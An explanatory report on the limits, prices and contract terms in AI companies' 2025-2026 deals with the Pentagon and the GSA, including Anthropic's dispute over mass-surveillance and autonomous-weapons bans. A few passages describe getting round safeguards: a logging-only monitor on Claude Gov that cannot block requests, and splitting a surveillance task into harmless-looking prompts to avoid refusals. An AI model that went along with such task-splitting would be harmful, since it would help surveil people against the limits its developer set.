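She concluded more broadly that the companies were much more closely integrated into military AI development than people had understood, which "casts some doubt" on the limits they say they have placed on it. Close cooperation could make a company less willing to object, especially with a production contract in prospect, but it could also make it easier for the company's engineers to notice misuse. The papers do not show which effect was stronger.

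Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment or answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company's tools support "legitimate national security work", including cyber defence, and refuse uses that cross its published limits. Evans said the signed agreement also contains these restrictions. The Pentagon replied to The Intercept about the disputed wording on refusals but did not address Khlaaf's or Goodfriend's criticisms of the wider collaboration.

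## What limits did the 2025 agreements place on military use?

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies known to have had contractual limits on military use between the 2025 awards and early 2026. Those limits barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The strongest evidence for them relates to Claude as supplied through other contractors, rather than to Anthropic's own $200 million agreement. OpenAI said its usage policies applied to its Pentagon work, but it is not publicly known whether its contract required this. No binding limit on military use of Google's or xAI's models is publicly known for this period.

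### When a website policy binds a customer

A usage policy on a company's website doesn't bind customers until they agree to it, usually by signing a contract that refers to the policy and makes it part of the agreement. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Anthropic's standard commercial terms do this by allowing customers to use its services only in compliance with the policy. Its terms for agencies that buy from the GSA catalogue contain a similar clause.

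The commercial terms also let Anthropic update the policy, so a customer's obligations can change after signing. Anthropic revised the policy two months after the Pentagon award, partly to simplify its "language on law enforcement use", according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*.

An other transaction agreement has no standard terms that automatically incorporate a company's policy. If the Pentagon's agreement neither mentioned that policy nor set limits of its own, the company could object to a particular use or decline further business, but it would struggle to show a breach.

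The agreement could also replace the policy with looser rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), the version in force at the time of the award, allowed the company to "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judged the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The public text therefore did not reliably show what the military could do with Claude.

### Anthropic's two limits

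The public policy would have ruled out much military work if applied in full. It prohibited customers from producing, modifying or designing weapons, and from tracking people's location or communications without their consent. It gave "battlefield management applications" as an example of such tracking.

In June 2024, a year before the award, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, describes a government addendum to the policy. The addendum lets agencies use Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which ordinary customers may not do.

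The best evidence on the military version comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in that lawsuit by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon received Claude through "platform partners", companies that build the model into their own software. By January 2026, the policy those partners had accepted also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the court found, as a fact the government did not dispute, that the Pentagon's version had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

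Both bans left some related military uses open. Dario Amodei set out their scope on 26 February 2026, during the dispute with the Pentagon, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. The surveillance ban did not cover foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

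The surveillance ban covered some things the law allows. Amodei gave the example that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble those records into a full picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, which is why the Pentagon's later demand for an "all lawful uses" term mattered.

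Anthropic also states in its complaint that its usage policy has "always prohibited" both uses "by its terms", but this is hard to confirm from the public version. The 2024 text does not mention autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its tracking rule is broad enough to cover the surveillance, but its weapons clause is about making and designing weapons. A commander who used Claude to operate an existing weapon might instead have broken the rule on battlefield management.

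The weapons clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* became more specific over time. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, has a version captured in March 2026 that also covers delivery processes for weapons but still doesn't mention autonomy. The current version prohibits software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the integration of weapons onto autonomous platforms. The court's finding about the military version therefore supports Anthropic's claim much better than the public policy of 2025 does.

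### Had the Pentagon agreed to them?

According to the complaint, the department "had previously agreed to those same conditions". The court found only that the platform partners agreed to the policy, not that the department signed it.

A government memo supports the same conclusion. Emil Michael, the under secretary who took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, wrote it in March 2026 to justify excluding Anthropic as a security risk. In a passage that the court quoted, he referred to the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", meaning a company that deals directly with the government and buys what it needs from other suppliers. The passage does not name the company, but it was very probably Palantir. Michael also complained in the memo that Anthropic had questioned a military use of Claude. Pirate Wires (2026), a news site that interviewed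 him, traced that complaint to an exchange with Palantir about the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

The limits were therefore part of a contract between two companies. If the military had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have had a claim against its partner. It would have had a claim against the Pentagon only if the department had accepted the same limits, either directly or in its contract with the partner.

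Michael nevertheless spoke as if the contracts bound the department. He told Pirate Wires that on reading them he had found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". Reuters reported a speech in which he described dozens of restrictions in agreements covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. Michael was defending the break with Anthropic and had a reason to make the terms sound burdensome. But by complaining about the restrictions, he acknowledged that they applied, which supports Anthropic's account.

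The Pentagon also worked under the restrictions for a long time without treating them as a danger. The court noted that, while they were in place, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review. According to the complaint, the department had never raised a concern about operating under the policy before the dispute.

It is less clear whether the July 2025 CDAO agreement contained the limits. Michael's account doesn't cover that agreement, because he was describing contracts signed under the Biden administration, which ended in January 2025. Those would include Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, announced in November 2024.

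The complaint describes the CDAO agreement as a plan to scope and develop uses for Claude and "eventually" design a prototype. That passage does not mention the usage policy, but a nearby one refers more generally to special terms in Anthropic's "existing contracts with the government". Amodei wrote that the two uses "have never been included in our contracts with the Department of War", which would naturally cover the July agreement, though a contract can leave out a use without forbidding it.

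According to Anthropic, the department demanded in late 2025 that the company abandon its policy for "all ongoing and future deployments" of Claude. The demand suggests that the policy already governed existing work, although that work may all have gone through partners.

The July agreement probably included the two bans. Anthropic required them of its partners and later gave up its place on military networks to keep them, so it would be odd for it to omit them from its first direct deal with CDAO. But this is an inference, and The Intercept's report on the heavily redacted contract papers quotes no usage restriction from Anthropic's 2025 agreement.

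The gap may have made little practical difference at the time. According to the complaint, work under the July agreement was mostly a search for suitable uses, so the partners' terms probably governed most of the military's actual use of Claude.

### Did the terms also bar planning strikes?

Michael said the earlier contracts barred the military from using the model to plan any operation that might lead to "kinetics", the military's word for physical force such as missiles and bombs. If that is right, Anthropic's restrictions originally went well beyond autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The public policy's rule against battlefield management makes the claim plausible.

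Other evidence counts against it, at least by early 2026. Amodei listed "operational planning" among the tasks for which the Pentagon was already using Claude. Michael's own memo described the use that Anthropic had questioned as "clearly permitted" under the terms of service. Stone noted reports that Claude had helped plan the Maduro raid, which according to Pirate Wires involved kinetic strikes. The terms could hardly have clearly permitted that use if they ruled out planning any operation that could end in explosions.

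The terms may have changed between Michael's review and the raid, since Anthropic had worked with the department on modifications, according to the complaint. Or Claude may only have analysed intelligence for the raid and done none of the planning. The contract text would settle this, but for now the two bans are the only restrictions both sides clearly agree were in place.

### How Anthropic could enforce its limits

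Anthropic had almost no way to enforce the bans. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker system that gives each prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to build profiles of thousands of Americans, Anthropic could have learned of it only from the customer, a contractor or the press.

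Anthropic also trains its models to follow human values and intentions, which can lead them to refuse requests. But it had designed Claude Gov to refuse less often, and a refusal depends on what the model can tell from the prompt. An analyst could split a surveillance project into many small requests that each look harmless. The bans therefore depended mainly on the Pentagon and its contractors following them.

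### OpenAI's policy before and after January 2024

OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, well before it won the Pentagon award. According to The American Bazaar's *DoD partners with OpenAI for a $200 million frontier AI pilot project* (2025), OpenAI's new policy wording was that users should not harm themselves or others. By the time of the award, the policy prohibited using OpenAI's services to "develop or use weapons" or to "injure others or destroy property".

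The new rules replaced a ban on all military work with bans on particular kinds of conduct. A military hospital could now use ChatGPT for its paperwork, and an army could use it to find gaps in its network defences.

OpenAI said that all uses under the pilot had to fit its usage policies, but the Pentagon's notice of the award has no such condition. If the contract incorporated those policies, OpenAI's statement was accurate and the limits were enforceable. Otherwise, the company was describing how it expected the Pentagon to behave.

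Read literally, the policy would exclude much of the "warfighting" work the Pentagon said it was buying, since an airstrike uses weapons, injures people and destroys property. OpenAI may have negotiated exceptions, as Anthropic did, or planned to limit its prototypes to tasks such as health care and purchasing. The published parts of the contract don't show which.

OpenAI's policy was less strict on surveillance than Anthropic's. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* noted that it restricted only the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". That may allow monitoring that the law authorises, including the purchase of personal data that worried Amodei. Gizmodo described Anthropic's policy as broader, with fewer exceptions.

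Anthropic's military terms had already been adapted for the Pentagon and OpenAI's public policy had not, so the two cannot be compared fairly. On paper, OpenAI's policy was stricter because it had a general ban on using weapons, while Anthropic's terms excluded only autonomous warfare. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement contains limits, but it said this after amending its contract for classified networks, so the statement does not show what the original June 2025 contract required.

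### Google and xAI

In February 2025, five months before the Pentagon awarded it a contract, Google removed a public pledge on weapons and surveillance. The Intercept described it as a self-imposed ban on using Google's AI for surveillance or for technologies mainly intended to injure people.

Google's pledge was a promise about its own conduct, and removing it did not change any customer's contract. The removal did make the Pentagon deal easier to defend, because Google would otherwise have had to explain how the pledge was consistent with an agreement that covered intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

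It is not publicly known which of Google's policies, if any, governed its defence customers after that. The seminars on "responsible AI" that Google agreed to lead do not restrict what officers may do with Gemini.

Even less is known about the limits in xAI's agreement. Like other developers, xAI has an acceptable use policy for its customers, but it is unknown whether the Pentagon agreement incorporated that policy.

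At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had "never raised" the company's concerns, according to an account that the court treated as undisputed. This suggests that Anthropic's rivals had not insisted on the same limits. But Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to give way at the time, and the account does not record him naming any company.

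Michael gave a slightly different account. He told Pirate Wires that he had started to renegotiate with all the model providers to "make sure there were none of these crazy terms". The other contracts may therefore have contained restrictions that he wanted to remove, or he may just have been checking. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he later said on a podcast that he wanted every company to have "the same exact terms". This suggests that their terms did not already match.

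### The rules company by company

The table covers the period before the 2026 changes for classified networks.

| Company | Rule in force | Known to bind the Pentagon? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through platform partners | Military version of the usage policy, with bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | In part. The partners agreed to it, and Michael spoke as if it bound the department, but the department's own contracts with them are not public. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; Pirate Wires |
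| Anthropic, July 2025 agreement | Probably the same two bans | Unknown. The government heavily redacted the released papers. | Anthropic; Amodei; The Intercept |
| OpenAI | Usage policy, with bans on developing or using weapons, injuring others and unauthorised monitoring | Unknown. OpenAI said that all uses had to comply, but the contract term is not public. | OpenAI; The American Bazaar; Gizmodo |
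| Google | Unknown. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. | Unknown. The government redacted many of the released papers. | The Intercept |
| xAI | Unknown for military customers | Unknown. The government redacted many of the released papers. | The Intercept |

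## What did the near-free offers to federal agencies include?

In August and September 2025, the four companies with Pentagon agreements offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar or less per agency. Each offer covered a business or government version of the chatbot for 12 to 18 months, usually with training or technical help. The companies made these sales through the GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, separately from their prototype agreements with the Pentagon.

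### OneGov and the Multiple Award Schedule

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government, so agencies do not have to negotiate their own deals. Agencies then usually buy through the Multiple Award Schedule, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes as a long-term contract that lets agencies buy commercial products from vendors GSA has already approved. xAI had announced in July that its products were available through the schedule.

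The schedule's main advantage is speed. Agencies normally spend months negotiating contract terms, but the schedule's terms are already in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the schedule on 5 August 2025, which made them available to buy. The OneGov offers that followed set the special prices.

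### The four offers

| Company | Announced | Price per agency | Product | Original term | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 August 2025 | $1 | ChatGPT Enterprise | One year | Federal agencies |
| Anthropic | 12 August 2025 | $1 | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | Up to one year | Civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts |
| Google | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 | Gemini for Government | One year | Federal agencies |
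| xAI | 25 September 2025 | $0.42 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 18 months | Federal agencies |

An agency eligible for all four could have bought them for $2.89.

GSA announced that OpenAI's offer included training and an extra 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. OpenAI also promised not to train future models on what federal employees typed or on the answers they received, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*.

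GSA advertised Anthropic's $1 offer as covering "all three branches" of government, but for the executive branch this meant civilian agencies. *OneGov Initiative*, a sales page from Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the offer, also lists only civilian, judicial and legislative agencies. The offer therefore seems to have excluded the Defense Department, which had signed its own agreement with Anthropic a month earlier.

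The two pages differ on what an agency received. GSA promised Anthropic's "frontier models", while Carahsoft's page limits access to Haiku and Sonnet, the smaller and mid-sized Claude models, but not Opus, the largest at the time. Both pages set the price per agency or organisation. Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026), a FedScoop news report, gives the price as $1 per user, which would have cost a large department far more and is probably a mistake.

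Besides a chatbot, Google's offer included its AI platform and tools and 20% off the list price of its cloud services, on top of an earlier 71% discount on its office software, as Will reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). *A Dollar a Year* (2026), Token Runner's web feature on the deals, dates the offer to 21 August.

xAI's was the cheapest and longest of the four. The company assigned engineers to help agencies install Grok and offered an "upgrade path" to subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits, according to GSA. Those subscriptions would also be aligned with the Pentagon's security levels and with FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud services. Since GSA described this as an upgrade, the 42-cent version probably lacked it, and agencies with sensitive data would have had to pay for the fuller product. Claude for Government,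 by contrast, came with approval at FedRAMP High, the strictest level for unclassified work.

### What happened to the prices

GSA argues that the offers gave federal staff good tools quickly and saved money. By September 2026, it put OneGov's total savings at nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million employees, according to Will's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026).

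Token Runner points out that GSA calculated the savings figure against list prices and that nobody has audited it. The figure works out at about $400 per employee, but agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have bought the same products at full price for every employee. Many would surely have bought fewer licences or none. Government employees did get access, though, and OpenAI said that more than a million of them could already use ChatGPT under its existing agreements.

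The case against near-free pricing is that, as with any introductory offer, staff learn a product, offices build their procedures around it, and the price goes up once leaving has become inconvenient. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies were already contending with "dependency on promotional pricing" as the first offers ran out.

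Two of the four companies have since moved to much higher prices. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list for federal buyers, showed these terms on 25 November 2026 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current name for AI):

| Company | Price | Until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
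| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the number a customer uses. After the change, an agency that had paid a flat dollar pays in proportion to its use. If its staff use tokens with a list price of $100,000, it owes OpenAI $50,000 or Anthropic $60,000.

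Anthropic estimated in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that the discounts would save the government $1 billion. If all of those savings come from the 40% discount, the government would pay $1.5 billion for what would be $2.5 billion of Claude at list prices. Anthropic also reported that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. It is hard to say how much of that growth came from the $1 price, since demand for AI tools was rising everywhere.

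Bills will also be less predictable. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner, which found that customers struggle to forecast costs because vendors do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. GSA advises agencies to set limits on usage and monitor it regularly.

The new agreements give buyers some protection. Neither requires a minimum purchase, so an agency pays nothing once it stops using the product. OpenAI also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a summary of GSA's documents, adds that OpenAI must report usage and savings data to GSA, that the two sides will review progress after a year, and that the deal includes "most-favored" pricing. Such pricing normally means that a buyer pays no more than comparable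 customers.

The renewals confirm the warning about price rises. They are weaker evidence of dependence on a vendor, since agencies may have stayed with ChatGPT or Claude because they found them worth the money, and two rivals were still available for less than a dollar. Agencies would be dependent if they paid more because retraining staff and rebuilding software around another model would cost too much.

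Google's and xAI's prices should not reassure buyers much. Google has extended its offer twice, in September and November 2026, but only for a few months each time. xAI's offer is still in its original 18 months, so buyers can't yet infer from its price what will happen at renewal. Both offers expire in early 2027.

### Anthropic's contract terms for GSA buyers

Each deal required agencies to accept conditions as well as a price, and Anthropic's conditions are the clearest example. Anthropic has a special version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* for agencies that buy from the GSA schedule through Carahsoft. The July 2025 text differs in several ways from what an ordinary business would sign.

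Agencies must follow Anthropic's usage policy and cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" that help Anthropic check compliance, including requests to verify who they are and how they use Claude. This matters most when an agency uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, because under the terms Anthropic then has no access to the agency's content and would have to ask the agency about its use.

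Anthropic could, as far as federal contract law allows, suspend or terminate service immediately if an agency or one of its users broke the terms. But in a formal dispute, Anthropic must keep performing the contract until the dispute ends and must comply with the decision of the agency's contracting officer. An agency that disagreed with Anthropic about what the usage policy allowed could therefore have a good argument for keeping its access in the meantime.

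The terms also protect agencies from sudden policy changes. Anthropic can update its usage policy by email, but an update doesn't apply during an existing order unless the agency buys more services or the law requires the change. An agency that ordered a year of Claude in mid-August 2025 would have kept the older policy even after Anthropic revised it that September. One clause requires the two sides to negotiate if an agency considers an update material, but under another the agency agrees in advance that such updates are not material.

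Anthropic may not train models on what agencies submit or on Claude's responses, with two exceptions. An agency can use Anthropic's fine-tuning service to adapt a model with its own data, as long as the training is solely for that agency's use. It can also join Anthropic's development partner programme by switching on a data-sharing setting, which lets Anthropic train its models on what the agency submits.

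In the most unusual term, Anthropic warrants that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate in accordance with" the relevant model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Anthropic also warrants that the services' overall security will not materially decrease during the order. A warranty is a contractual promise about a product, and breaking one can give the buyer a claim.

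If Anthropic claimed in a card that it had tested a model's ability to help make biological weapons but had never run the test, an agency could argue that the company had not developed the model in accordance with its card. The agency would have a weaker case if Anthropic had run the tests but the model later behaved worse than the card suggested, because Anthropic promised only how it "intended" the service to operate. Anthropic writes the cards itself, and the terms refer to a web page instead of attaching a fixed text. The warranty does not mention the company's safety framework.

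For most claims under the $1 offer, the terms cap damages at what the reseller paid Anthropic for the agency's use over the previous 12 months. That would be about a dollar, so the agency's practical remedy would be to stop using Claude. The main exceptions to the cap are fraud, copyright and other intellectual property claims, and death or injury caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

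These terms very probably governed the $1 orders from executive agencies, because Carahsoft sold the offer only through its GSA schedule contract, and the terms apply to agency orders under that contract. An individual order could still have changed the terms. It is less certain that they governed orders from Congress and the courts, because GSA told both to buy through their own contracts, on the terms of the OneGov agreement.

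The terms also include a provision for Defense Department users, although the $1 offer excluded the department. The military could apparently have bought Claude from the schedule at the normal price, and the usage policy would then have bound it directly. This does not show what the separate Pentagon agreement required.

Anthropic's terms are not a reliable guide to the other three companies' terms, since vendors on the schedule can have their own. GSA didn't mention usage policies or model cards when it announced the OpenAI and xAI offers, but the terms of those offers may still include them, because GSA also left them out of its announcement of Anthropic's offer, and Anthropic's terms contain both. OpenAI's promise not to train on agency data matches one of Anthropic's terms. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or xAI gave a warranty like Anthropic's.

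### Anthropic's removal and return

On 27 February 2026, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from the schedule and from USAi, its platform for trying out different companies' models. It was acting on President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. Carahsoft sold the $1 offer only through the schedule, so the removal also ended the usual way of buying it.

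The removal lasted five weeks. On 26 March, a federal court temporarily blocked the government from carrying out the president's order, and on 3 April GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic to its earlier position. The agency said it would make Claude available again on the schedule and in GSA Chat, its staff chatbot. GSA was responding to the court and made no new agreement with Anthropic.

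GSA's statement does not mention OneGov or the $1 price, but a return to the earlier position would naturally include both. The offer was available again by September. Carahsoft originally gave its end date as 10 August 2026, GSA's website later listed 30 September, and Will reported that the date then moved to 31 October.

On 27 October, four days before the earlier offer ended, GSA announced the current discount. The new agreement is broader. It covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and direct access for software developers, and it is open to state and local governments. Wilkinson noted that Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court but seemed to have solid relations with officials elsewhere in the government. GSA's price list describes the offer as open to "all federal" buyers, which would literally include the Defense Department, but the listing is weak evidence that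 the Pentagon can buy Claude this way while the dispute continues.

The episode showed that an agency that had built its work around Claude could lose access because of a dispute between Anthropic and another department, regardless of how much the agency paid. People debating the prices tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

### The draft clause on "any lawful" use

GSA published a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026, a week after it removed Anthropic. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. It covered purchases through GSA, so it would not have changed the Pentagon's agreements. But it closely resembled the "all lawful uses" term the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic.

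Under a second sentence, the AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, so Anthropic's usage policy could have stayed in its schedule contract but would have had no force wherever it forbade something lawful. For example, Anthropic could no longer have relied on its policy to object if an agency wanted to combine legally purchased records into profiles of Americans' movements.

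Two limits softened the draft. First, it did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numerical values that training produces. A company might have had to remove a filter that blocked certain requests, but it could have left unchanged a model that had learned in training to decline them. It is unclear from the text whether that learned refusal would still have been a breach, since a developer's training choices also reflect its policies. Second, an agency and a vendor could agree to revise the licence for an individual order, so vendors could have kept some restrictions by negotiating them order by order.

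Other provisions would have made a usage policy harder to enforce by requiring vendors to keep human review of government data to a strict minimum and log any access. That would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's right to ask how agencies used Claude. But vendors would also have had to tell the government within seven days of finding that a change to their service had materially weakened its safety guardrails.

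Jacobin's *Trump's Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards* argued that the clause would turn the demand that the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over in court into government-wide policy. The wording of the licence supports that reading. The article also claimed that officials could force companies to eliminate privacy protections, which is only partly right. The draft banned vendors from training on government data and restricted their access to it, but those rules protect the government's information and would do little for people an agency investigates with the model.

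Industry objected to the broad licence, to a ban on foreign AI components and to GSA's informal way of making the rule. GSA extended the comment period and published a heavily revised version on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), three lawyers at Jenner & Block, compared the drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* and found that GSA had removed both the "any lawful" licence and the rule against refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work set out in each contract or order, and only commercially available features.

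Refusals could still cause problems for contractors under the June version, which required them to "ensure" that a model was truthful and free of "ideological dogma". The March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to check how their models handle politically sensitive questions, because they could no longer use a provider's built-in content rules as an excuse.

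GSA received more than 75 comments on the revision, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It objected to being held responsible for models that it offers on its platform but does not control, as had been the case with Claude. Nvidia, the chip maker, warned that the rule would shut out openly published models, whose developers may have no relationship with the government and could not meet the rule's conditions.

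GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a deviation from its purchasing regulations, which allowed it to use new contract language before formal rulemaking. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the clause would take effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested. Pullin and colleagues wrote their comparison in July, so it does not show whether the October text kept the narrower licence. However, GSA had already dropped the "any lawful" wording after industry complaints, and a version written to meet more of those complaints is unlikely to have restored it.

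## How did the terms change when the models moved to classified networks?

The Pentagon stopped accepting its suppliers' lists of forbidden uses and demanded the right to use their models for any lawful purpose. xAI, OpenAI and Google agreed between February and April 2026, while Anthropic refused. OpenAI has published some of its clauses, and most of the limits in them restate existing law. Google's limits are known only from a press report, and no text of xAI's agreement is public.

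### The January 2026 memo

Anthropic says the department was already pressing it to give up its usage policy in late 2025. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand a rule for all suppliers in an AI strategy memo to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department's acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July, and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

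Lawfare traces the conflict with Anthropic to this memo. If Anthropic's dates are right, the conflict began earlier, and the memo turned a negotiating position into an order that officials had little freedom to waive.

The rest of the strategy explains some of the urgency. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement Congress had not written into law. One of his priority projects was to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

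### How the new term differs from a list of bans

A usage policy can forbid things that the law allows, but under an "all lawful uses" term, legality is the only test. Defense One (2026) explained that a military use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for force in general.

An "all lawful uses" term would allow some surveillance that Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would forbid. A defence agency might, for example, buy the location records of a million American phones from a data broker and use a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships, and whom they meet. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy such data, and that no current law stops it from using AI to analyse it on a huge scale.

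The first half of that example has already happened. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden's office found in 2021 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant. The agency's lawyers had approved the purchases.

The new term also changes who decides whether a use is allowed. Government lawyers normally make the first judgement on whether a military operation is legal, and on classified networks they make it in secret. A developer whose contract lists banned uses can object that a use is on the list, but without a list it has to argue that the government is breaking the law, probably without seeing the evidence.

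The Pentagon argues that elected governments and their officials, not private companies, should make national security decisions, within the law. Some of its critics partly agree. Heidy Khlaaf, who opposes weak safeguards on military models, told The Intercept that she was also worried about corporations making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". But the law has barely caught up with what AI can do, which weakens the Pentagon's argument because "lawful" leaves a great deal open.

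### GenAI.mil and the unclassified tools

Three of the companies accepted the term on unclassified systems first. Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose AI tools, on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that the platform can handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Staff can use it for work such as research and writing documents.

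Google and xAI agreed to "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from their models, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI deliberated for months, partly over how its employees would react, before it accepted the term and announced on 9 February 2026 that it was joining the platform. It kept ChatGPT's standard guardrails. Claude was not available on GenAI.mil.

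OpenAI's choice shows that a model can refuse to help with a use that the contract permits. An officer could ask ChatGPT to rank targets for a drone strike without breaking the law or the contract, but the model might still refuse. The public version refused when The Intercept asked it a similar question. The Pentagon therefore had two obstacles to remove, the usage policy and the model's refusals.

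Albergotti described the product as the same ChatGPT that civilians use. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) called it a "custom version", with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". The customisation may have been mostly in the hosting, since the announcement describes a government cloud that keeps military data separate and out of training for OpenAI's public models. The tasks it lists are office work, such as summarising policy documents and drafting procurement papers.

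Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called the legal term "hardly relevant" to unclassified systems. Intelligence analysis, weapons development and operational planning mostly take place on classified systems.

The platform has grown quickly. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used it and set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. OpenAI's figure of 3 million users seems to be the number of staff with access. The department also said the tools had cut many tasks "from months to days", but did not name any. Google's models on the platform have kept up with its public releases. In April the Pentagon added Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, Salcedo (2026) reported in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*.

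It is unclear whether the companies supply GenAI.mil under their 2025 prototype agreements. OpenAI said joining the platform built on the CDAO pilot, which could mean an amendment or a separate deal.

### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

In mid-February, OpenAI told Axios that classified work would need a new or modified agreement. On 23 February, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". They signed one four days later, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

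The next day OpenAI published extracts from the contract and named three "red lines", or uses it would not allow:

- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons systems
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems that score citizens on their behaviour

The first two are close to Anthropic's bans, and the third is an addition. The contract clauses are more qualified than the red lines. They open by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", and then set conditions:

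| Subject | Published clause | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where the rules require human control | Law, regulation or department policy |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The system will not take over decisions that need human approval | The same rules |
| Testing | Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous tests before deployment | Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, in its January 2023 version |
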